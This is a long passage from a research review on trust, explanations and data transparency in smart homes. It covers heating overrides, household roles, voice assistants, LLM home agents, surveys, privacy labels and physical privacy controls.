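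Skrebe and Stumpf (2017), in *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems*, first asked 14 people to imagine five situations with such a system and to help sketch its display. Participants wanted to step in when they were uncomfortable or when the system did something unexpected. In one situation, they woke at 5 a.m. to a warm room because the system needed two hours to reach the temperature set for the morning. Nine said they would lower the target temperature to stop the heating. In another, the system switched the heating off because of high demand, and seven wanted to override it. But when the system heated the home early to avoid a peak and participants understood the benefit, all of them accepted it.

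In the later experiment, 60 people saw five simulated situations with text, graphs, both or neither. Explanations, especially text, improved their understanding, as in other laboratory studies, but had no effect on trust. But people who *felt* they understood the system trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.61. A reassuring message that taught people nothing might therefore stop them interfering as well as an informative one would.

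Whether people should leave the system alone depends on what information the software has and whose interests it serves. In the early-morning case, the software has data on how long the house takes to warm up, which the resident may not know. If she turns the heating off at five and on again at seven, the house will be cold until nine. An explanation that persuades her to leave the heating on serves her if she wants a warm house at seven and doesn't mind a warm bedroom at five.

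When demand is high, however, the delay benefits the network, while the resident gets a colder room and a rebate, which was £5 in the imagined situations. She would lose the rebate if she turned the heating up three times in a month. That may be a fair trade for a healthy person with a blanket, but not for someone with poor circulation or a newborn baby, and the software has no information about who is in the room. One participant said she "would be very annoyed" that the system had taken control away and then offered £5. The system's explanation should state the trade and make it easy to refuse, rather than try to persuade everyone to accept it.

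*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026), a review of research on smart heating, warns that the response that is technically best for the grid may shift cost, inconvenience and the risk of cold to residents with little flexibility. It also points out that an override can have several causes. Someone may turn the heating up because she is cold, because she misunderstands the system, or because she can afford to that day. A fall in overrides therefore doesn't show that the system's explanation to residents has worked. The explanation may have prevented mistaken overrides, or it may have persuaded people to sit in the cold. In a system like Squid, overrides are also the only way the software learns what people want, so discouraging them would give it less to learn from.

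Neither of these studies took place in a heated home. Skrebe and Stumpf note that a temperature difference that looks small on paper may feel much larger. They planned a field study for the winter of 2017/18, which would be a better test because people might well accept a delayed start to their heating in an interview but not at home in January.

### More than one person in the house

Oliveira and colleagues studied a wider range of households than the Nest researchers did. In summer 2014 they began giving homes around Loughborough, England, radiator controls, motion detectors, smart plugs and other devices. They interviewed 17 households at the time and 19 about a year later, when people could keep the equipment or have it removed.

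Thirteen households gained some convenience, and 15 gained better control over which rooms they heated and when. One 71-year-old woman no longer had to lie on the floor with a torch to read a radiator valve. But 17 households couldn't control their lights remotely as they had hoped, because the software was too difficult or the equipment only switched sockets. Seven believed they had saved energy, though most households couldn't separate the effect of the equipment from that of the weather or other changes.

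The equipment was most useful to households with varied routines and to those in large houses with empty rooms, whereas the Nest's learning mostly suited people with regular habits. This is probably because of who makes the decisions. The Loughborough households largely set their own zones and triggers. People with changeable routines benefit a lot from being able to do that easily, but little from software that infers a routine from their past behaviour.

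In several homes one person ended up in charge. One man said his wife left the system to him because she was terrified of anything technical. Parents had hoped their children would learn from the technology, but the children lost interest or the parents kept control. In 18 of the 19 Nest households, a man was mainly responsible for the thermostat, and others in the house often used it like an ordinary thermostat. In *Learning to live in a smart home*, Hargreaves, Wilson and Hauxwell-Baldwin (2017) also followed households over time and concluded that the technology can disrupt a home and takes effort to learn.

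Explanations could make this imbalance smaller or larger. If the reason the heating went down appears only in the man's app, his wife has to ask him, and his trust in the system is little evidence of hers. Everyone in the room, including guests, can see a message on the wall.

### Smart speakers and language models

In *Studying Breakdowns in Interactions with Smart Speakers* (2019), Avdic and Vermeulen surveyed 117 people and interviewed 12 smart speaker owners. The owners explained their speakers in four ways: as a "dumb" speaker, as something that responds to triggers, as a device that does most of its work in the cloud, or, if they had a technical background, as a series of speech recognition steps. When a command failed, they usually turned towards or walked up to the speaker and repeated the command, or reached for their phone.

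Two of their experiences show how hard it is to find the cause of a fault when several companies' products work together. One man's speaker stopped recognising his request to turn on the light in one room, though it had worked the month before. He suspected an update, but couldn't tell whether Philips had changed the lights or Google had changed the speaker. Another man's speaker turned on his lights while he was on holiday. He could see on his phone that they were on, but he couldn't turn them off, and they stayed on for a week. He worried about what would happen with an oven.

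*Interacting with Alexa* (2026) uses logs, audio recordings and observation to follow one adult with Down syndrome who used a commercial voice assistant at home for nine months. The assistant helped with entertainment, information, routines and independence. But it handled unusual speech poorly, depended on particular wordings and did not keep track of context between requests. A user who has to find the right words by trial and error may reasonably conclude that the assistant is unreliable, even if it works well for most people.

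Assistants built on language models should be better at understanding varied wording. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The models handled explicit commands and simple questions relatively well, but were unreliable at setting up automation, resolving ambiguous requests and remembering personal preferences. This unevenness could make it hard for users to judge when to trust an assistant. A household that tries "turn off the kitchen light" twenty times without a failure has learned very little about whether the assistant will handle "make sure the house is warm when Mum comes".

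Few studies have yet observed people using these systems at home. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025), ten people used an assistant over 25 days, and their ratings of its personalisation and ease of use rose steadily. But the assistant ran on a laboratory computer, and participants used it for an average of about 46 minutes in total. *ELLA* (2026) placed a storytelling robot based on generative AI in ten families' homes for eight days, and parents kept diaries. The researchers had checked every story beforehand, which was sensible with young children, but the families therefore never encountered the unpredictable output that makes such systems difficult to trust.

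*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) studied what happens when people help build an assistant that will represent them. Twelve people in the UK filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model turned each person's answers into a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, each participant corrected the description and tried out the resulting agent on questions about household energy. Most came to think the agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could.

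Participants and agents then separately answered the same questions about topics such as charging an electric car and accepting power cuts. Agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers varied less and were more decisive and more abstract than the people's. Fell calls the combination of participation and openness about the process an "overtrust engine", because it makes people trust the agent while hiding where it misrepresents them.

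The first guideline that Corno and colleagues give is to involve users from the start. Involvement may well produce better systems, but it also leads users to trust whatever comes out, which complicates this advice. Fell points out that energy may be an especially difficult case, because few people have settled views on tariffs against which to check an agent. By contrast, someone who corrects a description of her morning routine knows whether it is right. Participants in Fell's study were also cautious about handing over decisions. At the start, all of them preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more freedom as it earned their trust. They never lived with their agents, so the study doesn't show whether a few bad tariff choices would have lowered their trust.

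### What living with a system can and cannot test

Results change over time, which a single session can't reveal. The father with the Nest would have counted as a satisfied user in February and a dissatisfied one in August. One of the 19 Nest households had given up the device by the end of the study, and the owner's explanation is evidence that a simulator test can't provide. Field studies also include household members who never open the app, such as a partner.

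Field studies provide much weaker evidence on whether transparency by itself changes trust. In most of them, every household had the same system, so there is no comparison group. Tullio and colleagues compared two versions, but with four people in each group. If they had ranked the eight people by how well they understood the system, and all four who saw the inputs had come out on top, a separation that complete, in either direction, would still occur by chance 2 times in 70, or about 3 per cent. If one neighbouring pair had changed places across the divide, the figure would be 4 in 70, which misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. The two groups also worked in different buildings under different managers, so even a clear difference might have had another cause.

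The participants are also unusual. The Nest owners were mostly well-off men with technical skills who had chosen to buy an expensive thermostat, and Abbott and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were already interested in such devices. Enthusiasts probably forgive more than other people would, but they also adjust more, and the participants who actively managed their temperature had the most trouble with the Nest's learning. A less interested household might have left the thermostat alone and had fewer problems.

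A field experiment could install the same heating system in two randomly assigned groups of homes and give explanations to only one group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, it would need about 64 homes in each group, far more than any of these studies had. Researchers would also have to find out which of the system's decisions were right. According to the 2026 heating review, few studies combine long-term logs with measured indoor conditions, the explanations that residents saw and accounts from everyone in the household. A log may show that a resident turned the heating back up, but not whether she was ill, had a visitor or hadn't understood the message.

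## Surveys and design studies of what people want to know

A log may show that a resident turned the heating back up, but researchers have to ask her what she would have liked to know beforehand. With surveys and design workshops, they can ask more people than a field study can include, and can ask about events that a household may experience once in ten years. However, participants may not understand the systems they are asked about as well as they think.

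### Questions people ask when something goes wrong

*Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (Lim and Dey, 2009) reports two experiments using scenarios about four applications. The first collected the kinds of information people asked for, and the second tested which kinds people would choose and whether that information would satisfy them. Demand depended on circumstances such as how critical the application's task was and whether the application had just behaved appropriately. Similarly, explanations mattered to Kizilcec's students only after a disappointing grade.

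Norval and Singh (2024), in *A Room With an Overview*, asked 126 people about smart homes through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Nearly all of them (94 per cent) had a smart device at home, and 45 per cent claimed advanced or expert technical knowledge. Each read two of four scenarios based on real concerns:

- The owner of a voice assistant has read that such devices constantly send recordings to their makers.
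- Windows that should open only when it is warm indoors open on a very cold night.
- The maker of a smart fridge changes its terms so that it can use the owner's food inventory for advertising.
- A front door that should lock after sunset stays unlocked.

Before they learned the cause, participants wrote down what they would most want to know. For the windows, 49 per cent wanted to know why they had opened, and the same share wanted to know which data source had triggered the opening. For the door, 45 per cent asked which data source had stopped it from locking, and 44 per cent asked how to prevent this in future. For the voice assistant and the fridge, just over half wanted to know what information had left the home.

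More than 80 per cent of respondents said they were interested in how smart devices operate and communicate. Many suggested that the system should alert them when something was inconsistent. This would be feasible in the case of the windows, because one of the home's three indoor temperature sensors was reporting far higher temperatures than the others. It would not have helped the feverish occupant of the flat, because the motion detectors there all registered no movement.

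### Two groups design a control panel

Norval and Singh then held two workshops of two hours each. Five people from the survey attended one, and six computer science students attended the other. Each group first wrote requirements for a transparent smart home on a shared online whiteboard and sorted them into things the system must, should or could do. The researchers grouped the resulting 55 requirements into nine categories. Five concern transparency:

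- **Oversee:** see what the home is doing.
- **Explore:** browse the information out of curiosity.
- **Investigate:** look into a particular incident.
- **Notify:** hear about unusual behaviour.
- **Usability:** get all this in a form that people can use.

The other four were control, safety, security and engagement. When 56 new people later divided 100 points among the five transparency categories, notification received the most (24.1) and exploring the least (15.1), though the differences were not statistically significant.

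Next, each group sketched a tablet or wall panel and worked out how someone would use it to investigate two problems. In one, a smart bulb changed colour and flashed by itself because somebody overseas was controlling it. In the other, a household saw gardening adverts on its television soon after installing a doorbell camera that overlooked the garden. The adverts actually came from the television's viewing history and from online purchases. The groups worked separately, but seven elements appeared in both designs:

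| Element | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Status indication | A sign on the home screen that something may be wrong |
| Devices list | Every connected device in the home |
| Rooms list | The same devices arranged by room |
| Privacy settings | Controls at the top of the settings page |
| System logs | A record of what happened and when |
| Connectivity records | Which devices and services communicate with each other |
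| Advertising inferences list | What advertisers have concluded about the household |

Both groups had asked for friendlier explanations than a system log provides, yet both included a log and used it to solve the mystery of the bulb. The students, who had more technical training, wrote their log more like an explanation, while the other group's looked more like a table.

The agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because both worked on the same two problems and a researcher told them what their pages would show as they designed them. A group given a problem about adverts is likely to invent a page about adverts. A group given a problem about a cold radiator might have designed a page of rules or a "why" button.

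### Sure of a wrong answer

Norval and Singh tested the shared elements by combining them into one design and showing it, screen by screen, to the 56 new participants. The participants explained in their own words what had caused each problem and rated how confident they were in their answer. These ratings measure confidence in one's own explanation rather than user confidence in the home.

| | Flashing bulb | Gardening adverts |
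|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | 37 (66%) | 51 (91%) |
| Extremely confident | 17 (30%) | 23 (41%) |
| Somewhat confident | 33 (59%) | 31 (55%) |
| Not at all confident | 6 (11%) | 2 (4%) |

Accuracy differed by 25 percentage points between the problems, but the share of people with at least some confidence differed by only 7. Nineteen people were wrong about the bulb and only six had no confidence in their answer, so at least thirteen had some confidence in a wrong explanation. People therefore did not generally know when they had misunderstood. Norval and Singh don't report which individuals were both confident and wrong, so everyone who was *extremely* confident may still have been right.

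The two problems also differed in how much participants had to infer. The adverts page gave the answer almost outright, whereas the log showed only that requests to the bulb came from overseas, and participants had to work out that somebody had broken in. Most of those who got it wrong blamed a technical fault. In a real home, such a person might restart or replace the bulb without dealing with the intruder. The panel showed the evidence correctly, and participants rated it as good on a standard usability questionnaire (72.1 out of 100). They also had an easier task than most residents would, because the screens came in the right order and were designed around these same two problems.

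In a 2017 study, Yarosh and her collaborator Pamela Zave, of AT&T Labs Research, described an imaginary smart lock with four automatic features to 20 people and asked whether the door would be locked or unlocked in each of 20 situations. Participants claimed to understand how the features should work together, but Norval and Singh report that the participants' mental models did not match the lock's behaviour.

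The difficulty is "feature interaction", where one feature requires a door to be locked and another requires it to be unlocked. This also explains why a door in the survey stayed unlocked after sunset. One feature locks the door in the evening, and another unlocks it when the owner's phone is near. The owner was at home with her phone several rooms away, but the lock's sensor still detected it. She could fully understand both features and still not know which takes priority.

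Yarosh found that people expect a lock to err on the side of staying locked, even when leaving it unlocked would be more convenient. This expectation is dangerous if the lock behaves differently, because someone who wrongly believes the door is locked has no reason to try the handle. Explaining each feature separately wouldn't help much, because people need to know the rule that settles conflicts between features. Alternatively, the designer could change the rule to match what people expect, though a lock that favours security will sometimes shut out someone who has only stepped outside briefly.

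### What people make of "20 per cent"

In the window and door scenarios, people asked about causes and data sources, but the system's certainty was not a recurring theme. Both systems followed fixed rules, so they had no estimate of certainty to report, whereas a home that predicts what its occupants want does. In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020) studied how people would interpret such an estimate.

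Twenty people in Taiwan, aged 20 to 33, took part in a laboratory furnished as a living room. Each acted out 12 short scenes, such as waking up and wanting the light on. A hidden researcher operated the appliances, while participants imagined that software was predicting their wishes from a ceiling camera. Sometimes the wrong appliance came on, and sometimes the right one came on too early or too late. In many scenes, participants received a confidence level by phone, watch or voice, in messages such as "I have 20% confidence that you want to turn on the AC".

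Most participants took the figure as something like a probability, but others read it differently. One thought it expressed a desire or urge, and said the system sounded like a secretary who does the work unwillingly. Another wondered whether 20 per cent for one thing meant 80 per cent for the opposite. A third said the figure made the product seem unfinished. Nine people preferred numbers and seven preferred words such as "high", though one of them pointed out that "high" could cover anything from 60 to 90 per cent.

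People wanted to know the system's certainty mainly when they could still change what it was about to do, or when it had made a mistake. Some did not care about it when tired or in a hurry. Most wanted the system to act without asking when its certainty was high and to ask when it was low, which is roughly the rule that Bellotti and Edwards proposed in 2001. Participants also considered how serious a mistake would be, which that rule leaves out; one said that a system should always ask before turning on the gas.

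Participants generally forgave a wrong action when the stated certainty was low, but resented it when the certainty was high. Some didn't count a correct action at 20 per cent certainty as a success, because they put it down to luck.

These reactions are only partly sensible. If the figures are accurate, a home that acts on ten predictions a day at 80 per cent will get about two wrong, so people who resent each mistake are treating 80 per cent as a guarantee. A home that acts on ten predictions at 20 per cent will get about eight wrong, and people who forgive those mistakes because the estimates were accurate are overlooking the poor decision to act on them. A few participants did wonder why the system had acted at all on such low confidence.

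Participants could also accept wrong predictions that made sense. One excused the system for turning on the wrong appliance because the two remote controls lay side by side. Another wanted the air conditioning but got the television, and reasoned that he might well have turned that on next. A plausible mistake suggests that the system has understood something about the person, so it may reduce trust less than an absurd one, even when both are equally useless.

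That tolerance can make the system worse. Some participants preferred to adapt to the software, and one kept staring at the light switch, hoping to raise the system's certainty. Chiang and colleagues warn that if people accept wrong predictions without correcting them, the system's estimates will probably deteriorate. Of the eleven people who mentioned how long the system should take to learn their habits, nine expected it to do so within a week. Each session lasted about 90 minutes, with one young adult alone in the room, so the experiment can't show how long people would stay tolerant with children and pets around.

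### Whose understanding a study measures

People who share a smart home may understand it very differently. Schulz, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *User Perceptions and Experiences with Smart Homes*, gave notebooks with nine tasks to 35 people in 16 shared smart homes. In one task, participants marked the devices on a floor plan and drew the connections between them. Most participants who had set up the system drew a network, while the others mainly drew separate devices.

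How people think their devices are connected affects what explanations they can ask for. Someone who sees a lamp and a door sensor as unrelated won't ask whether the sensor turned off the lamp. She may conclude that the bulb is dying and never look for the explanation in the app, however good it is. The product's instructions may not help either, since *You, Me, and IoT* (2020) found that unclear documentation leaves users with contradictory mental models of what devices do. A survey of one person per household will usually miss her if the respondent is the one who installed the devices.

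### Trust in national surveys

*Examining Canadian Smart Home Technology Users’ Perceptions of Privacy, Risks, Safety* (Di Nallo, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the newest large survey, analysed answers from 881 people who used at least one smart device in spring 2023. Most said they were their device's main user. The researchers recruited through their own networks and social media, and 93 per cent of respondents were under 40, so the results do not represent Canadians as a whole.

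Of the respondents, 67.9 per cent believed that their device collected no personal information. Among the 572 owners of smart speakers, 485 believed this, although 548 said they had read the terms and conditions. At least 461 owners, or four in five, must have given both answers. A smart speaker typically sends a recording of each request to its maker for processing, so these owners either had not read the terms or had learned little from them.

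Another comparison casts doubt on the answers. Of the same 572 people, 255 worried that companies were monitoring them through the device. At least 168 of those 255 must also have said that it collected no personal information. Some may have meant different things by the two answers, and others may have clicked through quickly for a chance at a gift card. Di Nallo and colleagues had already removed 278 responses with duplicate or invalid contact details.

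Speaker owners worried mostly about being monitored, while 28 of the 37 security-system owners with any concerns feared a malfunction. Three quarters of speaker owners said they worried less than when they first got the device, but 18 of those 37 security-system owners worried more. One possible reason is that owners can tell when an alarm malfunctions but not when a speaker shares recordings. Noticing no problems with a speaker is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

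*Trust in the smart home* (Cannizzaro, Procter and colleagues, 2020) is the better source for a representative sample. It reports a survey of 2,101 people in the UK, recruited to match the population by gender, age and education, who were asked how far they agreed with a series of statements. In the averages below, lower numbers mean more agreement, and 3 is the middle of the scale.

| Statement (shortened) | Everyone | Aged 18–24 | Aged 65+ |
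|---|---|---|---|
| I fully trust the devices not to fail | 3.37 | 3.16 | 3.54 |
| I trust companies not to use my data without consent | 3.22 | 2.84 | 3.40 |
| A privacy breach is likely | 2.29 | 2.32 | 2.25 |
| My devices exceeded my expectations | 2.88 | 2.47 | 3.20 |
| I intend to use such devices in future | 2.45 | 1.97 | 2.84 |

On average, people didn't trust the devices to work without fail and thought a privacy breach likely, but they still leaned towards using them. This is compatible with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. A person can expect a smart television to crash now and then and still want one, because little depends on it working.

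Older people trusted the devices less and owned fewer of them (1.39 on average, compared with 2.59 among the youngest). Length of experience probably doesn't explain the difference, because 41 per cent of the oldest group and 42 per cent of the youngest had owned smart devices for two years or more.

Cannizzaro and colleagues also examined how answers to their eight questions on trust were correlated. A single underlying factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variation. People who thought burglary or fraud through a hacked device was likely also tended to expect privacy breaches and to doubt that the devices would work properly. The answers seem to reflect one general attitude to smart homes rather than separate judgements about reliability, privacy and security. However, every question concerned smart-home devices in general, so respondents could not say that they trusted a thermostat but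 distrusted a lock. Anxiety about security incidents was associated with lower adoption.

### Why these correlations don't settle the question

Many other surveys link trust with adoption. *What Influences the Perceived Trust of a Voice-Enabled Smart Home System* lists several, including one in which older adults who had more trust were more willing to use smart-home services for health care. These surveys can't show that manufacturers would increase trust, and therefore sales, by making their products more transparent, because they compare people's attitudes without changing how much any system explains.

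Even a survey that measured transparency could make explanations seem to increase trust when they have no effect. In a hypothetical survey of 100 enthusiasts and 100 other owners of the same heating system, 80 of the enthusiasts read its explanations, but only 20 of the others do. If 70 per cent of enthusiasts and 30 per cent of the others trust the system, whether or not they read anything, then 62 per cent of readers trust it (56 enthusiasts and 6 others), compared with 38 per cent of non-readers (14 enthusiasts and 24 others). The difference arises only because enthusiasts are more likely both to read the explanations and to trust the system.

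The influence could also run the other way, as in some of the studies that Atf and Lewis combined. Surveys of current users, like the Canadian one, also leave out people who lost trust and got rid of the device, so long-term owners may seem more trusting than most people would be after using the product.

What people say they want to know is also a poor predictor of what they will use. More than 80 per cent of Norval and Singh's respondents wanted to know more about how their devices operate, but the residents who lived with McAreavey and colleagues' smart radiator valve made little use of its explanations, and attention to dashboards falls as owners settle in. A survey question takes a minute to answer and gives respondents a problem to think about, whereas people at home have to notice the problem themselves and, like some of Chiang and colleagues' participants, may have just come in from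 work and want only to sit down.

People can still have good reason to want information they rarely use. Few people look at the diagram inside a fuse box in a given year, but they want it there when the lights fail. A household that opens its system log only once, on the night when the windows let in the cold, has used it for the purpose that people in the survey described. Designers can therefore rely on surveys more for deciding what information a home should keep available than for deciding how much of it to display every day.

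## Studies of disclosing what is sensed and who receives it

Transparency about data covers what the sensors record, where the recordings go, who can see them and for how long. It differs from transparency about the system's behaviour, such as a log that can show why the windows opened on a cold night. The connectivity records in Norval and Singh's design, which show which devices and services exchange data, are an example of data transparency. Corno and colleagues covered data transparency in their guideline on privacy.

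Disclosing how a system works and disclosing who receives its data affect trust differently. A resident who learns that the lamps go out after ten minutes without movement knows how the software works and can change the rule. If she learns that the strip under her mattress sends a record of her sleep to its manufacturer every night, she learns something about whose interests the strip serves, which Lee and See call purpose, but nothing new about whether the flat will be warm in the morning.

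A disclosure about data usually concerns something that worked as its makers intended and that nobody at home would have noticed, whereas an explanation of behaviour usually follows something the occupant noticed and disliked. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google, which did not tell buyers that the hub of its Nest Secure alarm contained a microphone. An owner who found out had good reason to trust the company less, though the alarm worked no worse than before.

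Disclosure can also reassure users. In a laboratory study that Khatun and colleagues cite, about 30 per cent of users wrongly believed that their smart home collected no personal information such as their name. But 58 per cent thought their device stored their data for ever, when the devices discarded it after a time.

### Owners look at their own devices' traffic

In their August 2026 paper, Khatun and colleagues first studied people who had installed IoT Inspector, a free program that monitors a home network and lists the internet addresses each device contacts, how often it contacts them, and which countries they are in. Before seeing the list, participants rated the statement "My Smart Devices keep my best interests when handling my personal data". After at least five minutes with the list, they rated whether it had confirmed their expectations, whether the benefits of their devices offset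 the risks of disclosing information, and whether they meant to keep using the devices. They could also tick any communications they wanted to block.

Participants were unpaid, and only 35 of the 152 who answered the first questions answered the second set. Of those 35, 15 had disagreed that their devices served their interests and 11 had agreed. Afterwards, 28 said that most of their expectations had been confirmed. At least eight people therefore distrusted their devices and had their expectations confirmed, presumably because the devices behaved as badly as they had feared. Confirmation in this study thus reflects the accuracy of people's expectations more than their trust in the devices.

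The second study was an online experiment with 132 American adults. Each named the smart speaker, television or camera they used most and then saw what looked like a live report on its network traffic. The researchers had invented the report and told participants so at the end. Every version showed the same traffic to the manufacturer, but showed either about 0.2 or about 2.1 megabytes of advertising traffic.

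The table shows how strongly the answers were linked in each study. A value of 0.4 means that people one standard deviation higher on the first measure were on average 0.4 standard deviations higher on the second.

| Link | Own traffic (35 people) | Invented report (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust beforehand and expectations confirmed | 0.885 | 0.469 |
| Expectations confirmed and benefits worth the risks | 0.409 | 0.443 |
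| Benefits worth the risks and intention to continue | 0.395 | 0.546 |

The first figure looks too high, because the published totals allow an ordinary correlation of at most about 0.80, no matter which participants gave which answers. The model may have treated the answers as ranked categories, or the figure may be an error.

These links don't show that anyone's trust changed. Khatun and colleagues measured only one trusting belief, benevolence (that the devices act in the user's interest), and only before the report. They conclude that unexpected data practices erode satisfaction, but the first study asked about satisfaction only afterwards, and in the second a tenfold difference in advertising traffic had no reliable effect on satisfaction or the intention to continue. If anything, both were slightly higher among people who saw more advertising traffic. The experiment had no group without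 a report, so it can't show the effect of seeing one.

Participants who had trusted their device beforehand were more likely to say that the invented report confirmed that the device put their interests first. The report had nothing to do with their real devices, so their earlier trust can't have been a well-informed prediction of its contents. Part of the link must therefore come from trusting people interpreting the same kind of evidence more favorably.

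Participants' comments suggest why ten times the advertising traffic mattered so little. Sixty per cent of those shown the high figure said it matched their expectations, as did 58 per cent of those shown the low one. In the high-figure group, 11 of 65 said such practices were normal or unavoidable, compared with 4 of 65 in the low-figure group, where more people were pleasantly surprised. One participant wrote that people are "almost never given a choice but to accept their terms of service". Someone this resigned can learn exactly what a television transmits and keep using it, so researchers who measure satisfaction by continued use would count that person as satisfied.

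### Data practices and faults

In an earlier survey, people worried less about data practices than about faults. In *Ignorance is Bliss?*, Seymour and Such (2022) had 1,290 British owners of voice assistants read about a fictional person's assistant. Every description explained how the assistant carried out a request. Some also covered where the recordings went, faults such as mishearing or recording by accident, security risks, or a combination of these. Depending on the version, the assistant worked offline, used its maker's online services, or also used those of other companies.

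On a seven-point scale, people rated a privacy breach about half a point more likely when the assistant used online services. Reading about faults lowered their trust that the assistant would work by 0.81 points compared with reading about data practices.

In Seymour and Such's study, people who read about an assistant's data practices worried less than people who read about faults or security risks, but not reliably less than people who read only how the assistant worked. These comparisons support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that privacy explanations relieve privacy concerns. The categories also overlap, since accidental recording concerns data as much as reliability. The assistant belonged to Morgan rather than to the participants, so they weren't learning about a microphone in their own homes.

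The explanations had no significant effect on trust in the manufacturer, which depended more on the brand of assistant participants already owned. Participants also learned little from them about unfamiliar risks. A sixth of participants read that a dishonest developer can give an add-on the same name as a genuine one. When the researchers analysed 400 participants' own descriptions of the assistant, none mentioned this risk.

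### Labels in the shop

Disclosure before purchase reaches people while they can still choose another product. Several researchers have proposed labels for home devices modelled on food nutrition labels. For *Ask the Experts* (2020), researchers asked specialists what such a label should contain, then tried it in interviews with 15 people who had bought a smart-home device. According to *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023), this work identified 47 important factors. The proposed label has layers because shoppers are unlikely to read 47 entries in a shop.

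Buyers seem to value this information when they get it. *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* reports an experiment in which 180 people made choices designed to give them an incentive to be honest about what they would pay. They would pay a significant premium for better practices, with the largest premium for cloud storage that didn't identify them. But a label gets more attention in an experiment than on a crowded shelf. Khatun and colleagues cite interviews in which most buyers of such devices said that privacy and security hadn't been a major consideration.

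*IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) combined sales at a large Dutch online shop from January 2019 to August 2023 with a consumer association's tests of cameras, printers, speakers and watches. After allowing for price and other differences, a security and privacy rating 1.5 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10 was associated with 56 per cent higher sales, though the association was weaker for expensive devices. Devices whose product page stated in full how long the maker would supply updates sold 69 per cent more.

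That doesn't prove that the information increased sales. A shop may take more care over the pages of products that already sell well, and conscientious manufacturers may do better for other reasons. A more useful finding for calibrating trust is that devices with complete information at both shops studied had significantly better expert ratings for updates, so a buyer who took the information as a good sign would usually have been right. Customers' star ratings did not correlate with the experts' security and privacy ratings.

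Vetrivel and colleagues report that a government mandate has required Dutch online shops since 2020 to display how long a product will receive updates. Only 4.3 per cent of the product links they checked had complete information at both shops, and 27.8 per cent had it at at least one. The mandate concerns updates, so a shop can comply without telling a camera's buyer who receives the pictures.

The United States has chosen a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark. According to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), it would carry a QR code linking to details such as the promised period of security support. In October 2026 the Federal Communications Commission proposed that manufacturers renew their certification every three years, because a device that is secure when made may not be three years later. It is also considering more frequent checks for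 baby monitors and home cameras. *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the scheme's testing requirements are not yet settled. The name could mislead shoppers into thinking the label covers how a company uses recordings as well as its defences against hackers.

### A light that people have to believe

After the purchase, the usual disclosure is an indicator light or a mute button. As with a label, somebody who distrusts the device's maker has no reason to believe either one. In their April proposal, *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers have suppressed the light beside a laptop's camera. Many people put tape over the lens instead. Some unplug their smart speakers rather than rely on the mute button, even though a button can cut off the microphone completely.

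Tape works because everyone knows that an opaque object blocks a view. Do and colleagues want other controls to be as easy to understand. People should turn a sensor on and off by physically doing something to it, they should be able to perceive its state, and the sensor should stop when they have finished using it. The paper describes three prototypes:

- **Smart Webcam Cover** is a film over the lens that is opaque unless a current runs through it. The user presses a button to clear it, and it turns opaque when a separate light detector registers that the camera's indicator has gone off.
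- **Candid Mic** is a microphone in a hinged case, powered by light. Closing the case visibly breaks the wire between the power source and the electronics.
- **On-demand RFID** is a contactless tag, like those in door passes, with a gap in its aerial. Pressing the tag pushes red conductive liquid into the gap, and the liquid retreats when the user lets go.

The webcam cover closes when the camera's indicator light goes off, so an attacker who switches off the light to hide a recording also blocks the lens.

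In separate experiments with 20, 16 and 17 people, participants trusted each prototype more than the ordinary alternative, such as a manual cover or a commercial smart speaker. Trust here meant believing the device would capture nothing when they didn't want it to. The groups were small, and the first two consisted of people who already covered their webcams or worried about speakers recording them. People in those two groups may value visible protection more than most people do.

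The experiments also compared devices that really were safer, so they don't show whether people would spot one that only looked safe. Do and colleagues call this problem "privacy theater" and note that a manufacturer could hide a small energy store in a device like Candid Mic so that it kept recording after the wire parted. Visible protection can fail by accident too. Metal sleeves for contactless cards are easy to understand, but researchers found that they may not fully block the signal. Protection can even work without inspiring trust. An electronic filter that lets a microphone pass on only sounds people can't hear would keep conversations private, but someone who can't read a circuit board would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurance.

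A physical control is still better evidence than a light. Faking one takes a hidden part in every unit, which anyone who opens a unit might find, whereas a software update can change what a light means overnight. But a physical control is evidence only about what the device collects. Once Candid Mic is open, its owner has no more control over what happens to the recording than with any other speaker.

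This approach also suits some sensors much better than others. People can open a webcam for the hour they need it, but a fall detector that works only while somebody holds it open is useless. The motion detectors in the flat also have to run all day. When sensing must be continuous, a designer can choose a sensor that cannot record more than the task needs, such as a motion detector instead of a camera. This is also a physical guarantee, but the occupant needs to know what is inside the casing to appreciate it.

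### People who never agreed to the sensors

Do and colleagues limit their proposal to devices that people own and operate. They argue that building trust isn't a reasonable aim when an institution or another person has installed the sensor, because the people exposed to it get little benefit and often had no say.

*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) cites a classification of bystanders into visitors, people who live in the home without controlling the devices, and outsiders such as neighbours and passers-by. The person a system is meant to help can also be a bystander. *Inclusive Privacy Design for Older Adults Living in Ambient Assisted Living* (2022) points out that an older resident may use the devices every day without buying them, owning the home or controlling the privacy settings.

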